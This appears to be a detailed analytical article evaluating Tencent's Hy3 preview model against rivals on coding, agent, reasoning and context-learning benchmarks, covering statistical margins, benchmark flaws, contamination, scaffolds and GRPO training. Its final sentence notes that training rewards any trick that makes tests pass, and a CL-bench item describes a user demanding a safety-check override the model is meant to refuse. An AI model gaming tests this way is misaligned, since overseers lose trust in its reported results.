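Percentage gains are less informative when the starting point is very low. Hy2's predecessor scored 6.0 on this test, or 30 tasks, as Gülen reported in December. Hy2 solved almost nine times as many, a gain of 235 tasks, which is more than twice the gain Hy3 preview later made. A model that solves only 30 tasks has probably not learned to work as an agent, so that first jump is weak evidence of better programming skill. The gain from Hy2 to Hy3 preview is smaller but harder to explain this way, because Hy2 already solved more than half the tasks.

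Claude Opus 4.6 solved 404 tasks, 139 more than Hy2. Hy3 preview closed 77 per cent of that gap by solving 107 more tasks than Hy2. It still solved 32 fewer than Claude, and it failed a third more often, on 128 tasks compared with Claude's 96.

Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The tasks are a sample of all the bugs and questions that the benchmarks' makers could have chosen, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. If two models have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference is about

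$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

and a 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that. For Hy2 and Hy3 preview on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 2.97 points and the margin 5.8.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Verified** | | |
| Hy3 preview over Hy2 | 21.4 | ±5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over Hy3 preview | 6.4 | ±5.2 |
| GLM-5 over Hy3 preview | 3.4 | ±5.3 |
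| Kimi K2.5 over Hy3 preview | 2.4 | ±5.3 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.0** | | |
| Hy3 preview over Hy2 | 31.2 | ±13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over Hy3 preview | 11.0 | ±14.3 |
| **BrowseComp** | | |
| Hy3 preview over Hy2 | 38.4 | ±3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over Hy3 preview | about 17 | ±3.3 |
| **WideSearch** | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over Hy3 preview | 7.0 | at most ±8.6 |

The WideSearch margin is an upper limit because partial credit reduces the spread of the scores.

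The gains over Hy2 are too large to be due to chance. Claude's lead is clear on BrowseComp, just outside the margin of error on SWE-bench Verified, and within it on Terminal-Bench and WideSearch. These margins are too wide, though, because the formula assumes the two models were tested on different tasks. They were tested on the same ones, and tasks that both solved or both failed add nothing to the uncertainty. If Claude alone solved 50 of the SWE-bench tasks and Hy3 preview alone solved 18, the gap would still be 32 tasks, but the margin would shrink from 5.2 points to 3.2. Claude also leads on all four tests, which would be unlikely if the two models were equally good. The differences from GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Verified are small enough to be due to chance.

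Scores also vary between runs, because models generate tokens partly at random. *openJiuwen* (2026) lists 80.4 ± 1.2 for a later Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the test. With about 89 tasks, the choice of tasks alone would give a standard error of more than four points. The ±1.2 therefore probably covers only the variation between runs, and the full uncertainty is much larger.

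### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Expert programmers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, two months before Tencent launched Hy3 preview, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI said that many of the benchmark's tests reject correct answers and that some of the answers were in models' training data.

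For the first problem, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests insist on details that a correct solution need not have. One request concerns a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request, so a good solution with another name fails.
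- In 26 tasks, the tests cover work that the description leaves out. The original fix for one mathematical function dealt with three separate bugs. The agent reads about only one of them but has to pass the tests for all three.
- The other seven have assorted flaws.

These 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, the highest achievable score would be 418 tasks, or 83.6 per cent. Hy3 preview would then have failed 46 of the solvable tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 only 14. That would make Hy3 preview's failure rate more than three times as high as Claude's, compared with a third higher on the full benchmark. The true ratio is probably somewhere in between, since models do solve some of the flawed tasks. A gap of a few points near the top of this benchmark can therefore hide a large difference in reliability.

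Models may solve flawed tasks because they have memorized them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which Django version introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only the identification number of the task about the Django username bug described above, Gemini 3 Flash replied with the description, the corrected pattern and the line numbers.

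OpenAI did not test any of Tencent's models. But the tasks and their solutions have been public for years on sites that developers commonly use for training data, so Hy3 preview has very likely seen some of them. Hy2 probably had too, so memorization could explain the gain between them only if Hy3 preview had memorized many more solutions. The even larger gains on Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp make that less likely. The comparison with Claude is less certain, because OpenAI demonstrated contamination in an earlier Claude model, and nobody has measured whether Claude or Hy3 preview benefits more from contamination.

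OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's checks found less contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Hy3 preview scored 46.0 on Pro, according to *腾讯混元Hy3正式上线* (杨, 2026). That is 28 points lower than its score on Verified, but the gap doesn't measure contamination because Pro's tasks are also harder.

### How much depends on the scaffold

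All of these scores measure a model and its scaffold together. A good scaffold can help a model by giving it clear error messages, saving its progress or shortening the history before the context window fills up. To account for this, Terminal-Bench tests every model in a common scaffold, Terminus 2, and also in its developer's preferred scaffold where one exists, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes Terminus 2 as a single agent that follows Yao Shunyu's ReAct method. Terminus 2 summarizes its own history when fewer than about 8,000 tokens of context remain.

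No single scaffold is best for every model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared several scaffolds on 45 SWE-bench tasks, with four attempts at each. It reports that Codex CLI gave the highest average for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6-35B, while OpenCode gave the highest for MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7. Scores also depend on the scoring rule. In a third scaffold, Pi CLI, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 35.6 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt, but 46.7 per cent if one success in four attempts was enough.

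Changing the scaffold can shift a model's score by more than the gaps between rival models. In *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday agent work, GLM-5 scored 31.0 in Claude Code and 46.4 in another scaffold, Hermes Agent. Scores for Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro ranged from 29.9 to 48.1.

Tencent tested its own models, and its written account of the results does not specify the scaffold, the number of attempts or the reasoning effort. On BrowseComp, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 each scored about 14 points higher when old search results were cleared from the context. Hy3 preview's 67.1 is well below their scores with clearing but above their scores without it, so its ranking depends on whether Tencent also cleared old results.

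Tencent recommends high reasoning effort for coding and other complex tasks and probably used it for the benchmarks, so a developer who leaves the model on its default setting should expect lower scores.

The comparison between Hy2 and Hy3 preview avoids some of these problems because Tencent tested both models. But Hy2's score of 53.0 is the same one Tencent published in December. If Tencent reused it instead of running Hy2 again, the 21.4-point gain would include any improvements to the scaffold since then. Those improvements are unlikely to account for most of the gain. The largest differences in WildClawBench are between scaffolds that different teams built, often for other models, whereas Tencent would have chosen a scaffold that suited Hy2 in December too.

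Tencent later reported that the full Hy3's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified varies by no more than 4 per cent between the scaffolds CodeBuddy, Cline and KiloCode. It attributed this consistency to work done since the preview, including fixes to unreliable tool calls, so Hy3 preview probably varied more. Even a 4 per cent difference could change the ranking of Hy3 preview, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

### ClawEval and WildClawBench

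Tencent also cites good results on ClawEval and WildClawBench as "a sign that its agent capabilities are becoming practical". Both benchmarks test models in the setting of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can use a person's files, browser, email and calendar.

WildClawBench has 60 tasks, some in English and some in Chinese. In one, the agent negotiates a meeting time over several rounds of email. In another, it looks for passwords and keys left in the history of a large software project. Others involve images or video, such as clipping the goals from a recording of a football match. Fixed programs check some of the results and GPT-5.4 judges the rest, and the agent gets credit for partial success. The researchers keep the reference answers off the machine until the agent has finished.

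The main ranking in *WildClawBench* uses the OpenClaw scaffold for every model, so it is a fairer comparison than one assembled from developers' own reports. It includes the full Hy3 but not the preview. The full Hy3 scores 49.7, compared with 51.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, 42.6 for GLM-5 and 30.8 for Kimi K2.5. It had more post-training than the preview, so its score doesn't measure how close the preview was to Claude in April.

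Tencent reports a higher score of 53.6 for the full Hy3, which would put it ahead of Opus 4.6. But 字母榜's *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026) notes that Tencent used only text tasks and set a limit of 35 turns. The public ranking includes tasks with images and video, so the two scores aren't comparable.

For ClawEval, Tencent reports pass^3, which counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts. This suits an assistant that people rely on every day, because they need it to succeed consistently. Another measure, pass@3, requires only one success in three. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt would have a pass^3 of 0.8³, or 51 per cent, and a pass@3 of 1 − 0.2³, or 99 per cent. Scores on the two measures therefore cannot be compared directly. The full Hy3 reached a pass^3 of 68.5 on ClawEval, as 杨 reported, ahead of 65.2 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max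 and 62.4 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

On suyoumo's OpenClaw leaderboard, Hy3 preview made three attempts at each of 102 tasks and succeeded in 49.4 per cent of attempts. It succeeded in all three attempts on 41.6 per cent of tasks (pass^3) and in at least one on 56.6 per cent (pass@3). If every task had been equally hard, the same average would have produced a pass^3 of 12 per cent and a pass@3 of 87 per cent. The actual figures are much closer together because on most tasks the model either succeeded every time or failed every time, so running it again on a failed task would seldom help.

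### Newer Claude models

Claude Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's best public model when Tencent launched Hy3 preview. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 a week earlier, on 16 April. It had also announced Claude Mythos Preview that month, but gave only selected organizations access.

*Claude Opus 4.7 vs Tencent Hy3 Preview* gives Opus 4.7 a score of 87.6 on SWE-bench Verified, or 438 tasks solved. Hy3 preview trails it by 66 tasks, or 13.2 points, with a margin of error of about 4.8 points, and fails about twice as often. The page also mistakenly describes 87.6 as a 13-point improvement over Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8. The actual improvement is 6.8 points.

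Opus 4.7 solved 438 tasks, 20 more than the 418 that remain without OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks, so it must have solved at least 20 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed what their tests required or remembered the answers, so part of its lead may not carry over to new bugs.

Hy3 preview scored 74.4 on SWE-bench Verified, roughly matching the best models of August 2025, about eight months before its own release. According to OpenAI, the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 in the six months before its February 2026 announcement.

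Anthropic has since released stronger Claude models, and its strongest public model as of December 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. The earlier Fable 5 scored 80.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the full Hy3 scored 71.7, though possibly in a different scaffold. On WildClawBench, Opus 4.8 leads the Claude models with 64.7, 15 points above the full Hy3. Terminal-Bench has also changed. *ThunderSync* (2026) uses version 4.0, which has 66 tasks, and warns against treating scores from version 2.0 as a baseline for it. Hy3 preview's 54.4 is therefore useful for comparing it with other models from early 2026, but not with current ones.

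## Reasoning, use of long documents, and what outside testers found

Tencent also tested Hy3 preview on exam questions in mathematics and science, and on tasks that require close reading of long documents. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran one of the same science tests and got almost the same score as Tencent. But Hy3 preview scored clearly below Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 on Artificial Analysis's wider set of tests, although it roughly matched both models on Tencent's coding benchmarks.

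### Two recent exams

Tencent gave the model the spring 2026 qualifying exam for mathematics doctoral students at Tsinghua University's Qiuzhen College. The exam tests whether students know the core of the subject well enough to do research. Hy3 preview scored 88.4, averaged over three runs. Tencent said in its launch text, which the investor site Futunn reposted, that this was the highest score of any Chinese model.

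The exam was so recent that Hy3 preview is unlikely to have memorized the answers. But an exam has few questions, so another year's exam could have given a noticeably different score, even averaged over three runs. Doctoral mathematics exams also usually ask for proofs, so the score depends on how strict the markers were, and Tencent's written account does not identify them.

The model scored 87.8 on the 2025 China High School Biology Olympiad. This is weaker evidence of reasoning because the questions were at least several months old when Tencent trained the model, and biology competitions test factual knowledge more than mathematics exams do. Tencent also cites good results on FrontierScience-Olympiad and IMOAnswerBench, two sets of competition-style problems with short, easily checked answers.

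### GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers kept questions that specialists answered correctly and most other people got wrong, even with access to the web. Each question has four options, so guessing would give a score of about 25 per cent.

Tencent reports that Hy3 preview scored 87.2 per cent on GPQA Diamond, and Artificial Analysis measured 86.7, a difference equivalent to one question. Grading is unlikely to have affected either score much, because the model has to end its response with a letter, which a program then reads (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The close match is good evidence that Tencent reported this score accurately. The score is less useful for comparing Hy3 preview with the best models, because many of them now score close to the maximum.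 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index in September for that reason.

Humanity's Last Exam is much harder. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes its 2,500 questions, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from specialists in many fields. Tencent's model card gives a score of 30, with an asterisk. The asterisk most likely means that Tencent used only the text questions, since some questions include images, which Hy3 preview cannot read. It probably does not mean that the model could search the web, because tools usually raise scores on this test much higher.

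Artificial Analysis measured 25.5 per cent in April, 4.5 points below Tencent's figure, and now lists 27.8 per cent. The score probably rose because the grader changed. Answers to this test can be worded in many ways, so a second model judges whether they match the reference answers. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader. Scores calculated by programs, such as the one for GPQA Diamond, did not change. The new grader therefore probably accounts for about half of the original gap with Tencent, and a different selection of questions could account for the rest.

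Hy3 preview was well behind the leaders by either measurement. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published a week after Tencent's launch, lists Humanity's Last Exam scores of 34 to 36 per cent for the three best open-weight models, 44 for GPT-5.5 and 45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Those scores came from the old grader, so they should be compared with Hy3 preview's 25.5.

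### What CL-bench measures

Most exam questions test what a model learned in training, but people at work more often need it to use something it has never seen, such as a new product manual or a client's contract. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context learning, which means picking up new knowledge from the text supplied with a task and then applying it. The researchers, who include Yao Shunyu, come from Tencent and Fudan University in Shanghai.

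CL-bench has 1,899 tasks based on 500 source texts, called contexts. Specialists wrote the contexts so that a model could not already know their contents. Some describe fictional subjects, such as the legal system of an invented country. Others alter real facts or definitions, and the rest cover very new or obscure subjects. Writing a context and its tasks took about 20 hours on average. When the researchers removed the contexts, the model they tested solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks.

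One task gives the model the manual for a drone delivery system. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that isn't in the manual. The model is supposed to refuse and write a safe alternative using only commands from the manual, including the one that requests permission to enter the airspace. Gemini 3 Pro rejected the invented function but left out the airspace request and never entered the drone's number or destination.

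For each task, the specialists wrote a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average. GPT-5.1 compares the answer with the checklist, and the model gets credit only if it meets every requirement. Gemini met two of four in the drone task, so it scored zero. This rule keeps scores low even for models that get most things right. If a model met each requirement with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all of them on an average task would be

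$$0.9^{16.6}\approx 0.17$$

Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. The Think version of Hy2 also solved 17.2 per cent and ranked sixth, while GPT-5.1 led with 23.7 per cent. Hy2 did worst at working out rules from data or simulations, solving 8.9 per cent of those tasks. The paper appeared in February, before Hy3 preview. Tencent later claimed "solid gains" in context learning for Hy3 preview.

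### Group chats, notes and workout logs

Tencent and Fudan followed CL-bench with *CL-bench Life* (2026), which tests models on everyday material and is the most detailed academic evaluation of Hy3 preview. It has 405 tasks, each with its own context, and uses the same all-or-nothing grading as CL-bench. In one, the model has to work out the final date, venue and organizer of a book club dinner from a long group chat in which the members keep changing their plans. In another, it compares workout logs from before and after an injury to tell which muscles have recovered.

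Hy3 preview came fourth of the ten models. The table shows the top six, all with reasoning on, and how often each model's failed answers did not use relevant material or misinterpreted it. One answer can contain both errors.

| | Tasks solved (%) | Failures that ignored material (%) | Failures that misused it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.3 | 36.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0 | 38.9 | 76.0 |
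| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.9 | 44.4 | 77.8 |
| Hy3 preview | 15.7 | 35.2 | 84.2 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 15.5 | 41.4 | 80.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.2 | 45.3 | 80.2 |

The order of these six is uncertain. With 405 tasks, the margin of error for a gap between two models is about five percentage points, and Claude led Hy3 preview by only about five tasks, or one percentage point. Hy3 preview had the best score of the ten models on personal notes, diaries and to-do lists, at 20.0 per cent, but it led the next model by only two or three of the 45 tasks in that category.

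When Hy3 preview failed, it was the least likely of the ten models to have ignored relevant material but the second most likely to have misused it. It tends to find the right passages and then draw the wrong conclusion from them. In group chats, it often attributed statements to the wrong person. Someone who asks it to summarize a meeting should therefore check who said what, even if the summary appears complete.

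Neither test measures how well the model uses its full context window of about 256,000 tokens. The average context is 10,400 tokens in CL-bench and 19,400 in CL-bench Life, and the longest in either is about 171,000. Hy3 preview scored 54.7 per cent in April on AA-LCR, a separate test by Artificial Analysis of reasoning over long documents. The current figure is 64.7 per cent, but Artificial Analysis has since changed both the grader and the version of the test, so the increase doesn't mean the model improved.

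### Whether Tencent's own tests are fair

If Tencent's training data came from the same business situations as the two benchmarks, Hy3 preview got more training on such tasks than its rivals did. Dou and colleagues note that the CL-bench data was finished only after Hy2's release, so Tencent could not have trained Hy2 on it. That reasoning does not apply to Hy3 preview, which Tencent trained when CL-bench was complete or nearly so. Tencent may have kept the tasks out of the training data, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

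The results show little sign of favoritism, since Tencent published a test on which its own Hy2 came sixth. The grading also seems sound. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded answers from CL-bench Life, each agreed with GPT-5.1 in about 93 per cent of cases. Most answers fail, so two graders who failed nearly all of them would often agree by chance. *CL-bench Life* also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of graders scored between 0.71 and 0.77.

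A benchmark can also be unfair if its checklists require things a reader could not know, a flaw OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. CL-bench mostly avoids this problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined 17,502 "specification items" from the benchmark and traced 95.5 per cent of them to the task or its context. Only 70 items, or 0.4 per cent, could not be derived from the context. Most of the remaining items came from excerpts too short to judge.

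The research group Epoch AI lists both benchmarks, but its *CL-bench* and *CL-bench Life* listings do not independently confirm the scores, because they take their results from the public leaderboard that the benchmarks' makers set up.

Tencent's internal coding tests are much weaker evidence, because nobody outside the company can run them. Hy-Backend covers server-side software, and Hy-Vibe Bench is based on how real users work with a coding assistant. Tencent also reports that Hy3 preview raised the success rate for generating presentations in Tencent Docs by 20 per cent compared with Hy2, and achieved a success rate above 99.99 per cent in CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy. The second figure almost certainly counts requests completed without a technical fault, not correct code, since the model fails a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

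### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a single score, the Intelligence Index. Tencent released Hy3 preview while version 4.0 of the index was in use (January to June 2026). That version weights four areas equally: agent work, coding, science and general ability. Its ten tests include GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and a set of unpublished research problems in physics.

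Hy3 preview scored 41.9 with reasoning, according to Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)* (2026), which copied the data five days after launch. Design for Online's *Tencent: Hy3 preview (free)* (2026) gives the same figure. In its direct mode, the model scored 33.7, as Design for Online's *Tencent: Hy3 preview* shows. Reasoning helps far more with some kinds of work than others:

| | With reasoning | Direct |
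|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 41.9 | 33.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.7 | 73.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.5 | 6.3 |
| Agent tests combined | 63.4 | 49.7 |
| Coding tests combined | 36.5 | 34.3 |

Leaving the model in direct mode, its default, lowers its scores slightly on these coding tests but a lot on difficult science questions and agent work.

The next table compares Hy3 preview with other models on the same version of the index. Most index scores come from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the full ranking from 31 May. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 come from *GLM-5 Scales Up*. The last column comes from an archived copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, dated 29 April.

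| | Intelligence Index v4.0 | GDPval-AA rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 1777 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 1753 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 1485 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 1619 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 1400 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 1287 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46 | 1416 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43 | 1298 |
| Hy3 preview | 42 | 1241 |

Alibaba's two Qwen models are the most awkward comparison for Tencent, which had argued that about 300 billion parameters gave the best balance of ability and efficiency. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters in total, less than a tenth as many as Hy3 preview, and scored four points higher. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters at a time and scored about the same as Hy3 preview. Small models can do well on an index partly because their developers trained them for its tests. Even so, these results suggest that Tencent had not yet got as much out of its model as its size allowed,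 which is consistent with releasing it as a preview.

GDPval-AA is the part of the index closest to office work. Models get 220 tasks from 44 occupations and produce documents, slides or spreadsheets. Another model then compares two results at a time without knowing which model made them. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins:

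$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The grader should therefore prefer Hy3 preview's work to Claude Opus 4.6's about 10 per cent of the time, to GLM-5's about 29 per cent and to Kimi K2.5's about 43 per cent. The gaps with Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 are clear, but the gap with Kimi K2.5 is small enough to be uncertain. Tencent built Hy3 preview partly for office work, so this is a more serious weakness than a low score in physics.

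Hy3 preview did best on τ²-Bench Telecom, where it scored 92.7 per cent. In this test, the model helps a simulated customer with a phone problem and succeeds only if the phone works at the end. On Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of 44 difficult command-line tasks, it scored 34.1, compared with 43 to 46 for the three best open-weight models and 61 for GPT-5.5.

Scores from later versions of the index are not comparable with these. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1, which has harder agent tests, and most scores fell. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro dropped from 54 to 42, though the model had not changed. Its new score matches Hy3 preview's old one, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that the two models were equal.

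### An outside comparison with Hy2

suyoumo's OpenClaw leaderboard, which gave Hy3 preview 102 agent tasks, also offers a rare outside measurement of Hy2. *hunyuan-2.0-instruct* (2026) has the results for its Instruct version.

| | Hy2 Instruct | Hy3 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on an average attempt (%) | 31.1 | 49.4 |
| Succeeded in all three attempts (%) | 15.9 | 41.6 |
| Average time per task (seconds) | 122 | 56 |
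| Total tokens used (millions) | 63.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety score | 62.1 | 61.1 |

The leaderboard also lists 22 tasks passed for Hy2 and 59 for Hy3 preview, apparently counted under different rules. Under the stricter rule, Hy3 preview passed 49, still more than twice as many as Hy2. This supports Tencent's claim of a large improvement in agent work, though the safety score did not improve. The test does not show how much of the gain in tasks passed comes from reasoning, because Hy2's Instruct version answers directly and the leaderboard does not give Hy3 preview's reasoning setting.

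### Reports from users

Some users complained that Hy3 preview got stuck in reasoning loops, repeating the same steps without reaching an answer. These reports show that loops can happen but not how often, because people are more likely to post about a failure than an ordinary success. Users also often leave out the prompt, the reasoning setting or the company running the model, which makes it hard to tell whether the model itself was the cause. Heavy compression or a temperature well below the 0.9 that Tencent recommends can also make a model repeat itself. Informal tests that went well are equally weak evidence for the same reasons.

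Token counts are more useful. According to Dataconomy's copy of the data, Hy3 preview produced 120 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 47 million for open-weight models of similar size. Part of the difference is due to Artificial Analysis including models that don't reason in the comparison. The total also doesn't show whether the model occasionally loops or thinks at length about everything. To find out, a tester would have to run the same prompts many times and count the answers that hit the length limit. On suyoumo's tasks, Hy3 preview used half as many tokens as Hy2, so runaway reasoning was probably uncommon there.

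## Where the gains came from: the training rebuild and the later releases

Tencent has not published enough about Hy3 preview's training to show exactly why it improved so much on Hy2. The gains in coding and search most likely came mainly from reinforcement learning on a larger set of tasks, probably helped by a stronger base model. The best evidence for this is the full Hy3, which Tencent produced less than eleven weeks later with the same architecture and more post-training.

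### What Tencent disclosed and what it left out

On the model card, Tencent attributes the gains in coding and agent work to its rebuilt infrastructure for reinforcement learning and "larger-scale training tasks". Yao Shunyu told a Tencent Cloud conference on 5 June that there are no secrets, that a developer has to get the infrastructure and the data right, and that the algorithms are "relatively simple", according to the machine-translated transcript in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). He said his teams had also made large changes to the data and the internal tests, with more varied material and more realistic problems.

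Yao argued that even a pure coding agent needs much more than coding data, because it also has to converse, search, follow instructions and reason. He expects training for one product to help in others, for example by carrying chat and search skills from Yuanbao over to WorkBuddy. That is plausible, but he gave no measurements.

Guangming Sheng, who leads reinforcement-learning infrastructure at Tencent, gives some technical detail in a set of slides. *ML Infrastructure* lists the training methods and kinds of reward that the in-house system supports, but doesn't identify which ones Tencent used for Hy3 preview.

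| | What Tencent has disclosed | What it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | More varied and of higher quality than before | The number of tokens, their sources, and how much text other models wrote |
| Computing | A rebuilt infrastructure | The number and type of chips, and the length of the training run |
| Tasks for reinforcement learning | A larger scale than before | How many there were, of what kinds, and how hard |
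| Rewards | The system supports checking programs, reward models and human feedback | Which of these it used for which tasks |
| Algorithm | The system supports several | Which one trained Hy3 preview |

Developers often give such details in a technical report. Tencent published one for Hunyuan-Large in 2024, and the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) covers another of its older models. Tencent does not appear to have published one for Hy3 preview or the full Hy3. The model card doesn't link to one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), an August paper on gaps in language models' knowledge, cites a technical report for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra but Tencent's July press release for Hy3.

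Tencent has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how DeepSeek first trained V3's base model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the right format and consistent use of one language. DeepSeek then had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and trained it on these and other material, about 800,000 examples in all. A second round of reinforcement learning added reward models, which are trained to predict what people prefer. DeepSeek also trained a version called R1-Zero with no worked examples, which showed how much reinforcement learning could do alone.

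A rough calculation can at least show whether a complete pre-training run would fit into Tencent's three months. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so each trillion tokens would need

$$6\times 21\times10^{9}\times10^{12}\approx1.3\times10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training Hy3 preview on that much text would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If 10,000 chips each sustained 50 trillion operations per second, about a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's H20, they would have finished in 43 days. Tencent has not said what it used, but Sheng describes pre-training software designed to survive faults across tens of thousands of chips. The schedule was therefore tight but feasible.

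### How a model learns from a coding task

Reinforcement learning works especially well on tasks with checkable answers, because a program can grade millions of attempts without human help. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose the task is to fix the Django bug that lets usernames end in a line break.

1. The training program gives the model the same task several times, say eight. The attempts differ because the model draws its tokens partly at random.
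2. A checking program runs tests on the code from each attempt. It gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those in the others less likely.
5. It moves on to other tasks, using the updated model.

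If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and the group has $G$ attempts, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of the eight attempts pass the tests, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failed one has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

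Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training on a successful attempt also reinforces any pointless steps in it. Over many attempts this largely evens out, because pointless steps also appear in failures. The step that matters here, replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, appears mostly in successes.

The training program then tries to maximize this objective, averaged over many tasks:

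$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t})\,A_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $L_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the updated model gives to token $t$, divided by the probability the model gave it when making the attempt. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, which limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a common choice, and a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.20, raising it above 0.24 brings no further benefit.

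*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses this form of the objective. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes the original version, which also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing. In *DeepSeekMath*, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH, the set of competition problems that Tencent also uses to test its base model. The drawback, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is that developers usually run GRPO with many more attempts per task, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how the others did.

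### Why the supply of tasks matters

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one success and one failure.

How often a group qualifies depends on how hard the task is for the model. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts give a mixed result is

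$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8$$

This is over 99 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent, but less than 8 per cent at a success rate of 1 or 99 per cent. Tasks also become easier as the model improves, so one that was useful in February may be too easy by April. This is one reason why "larger-scale training tasks" could matter more than a new algorithm. For software work, each task also needs a working copy of the project and tests that are hard to cheat, since the training rewards any trick that makes the tests pass.

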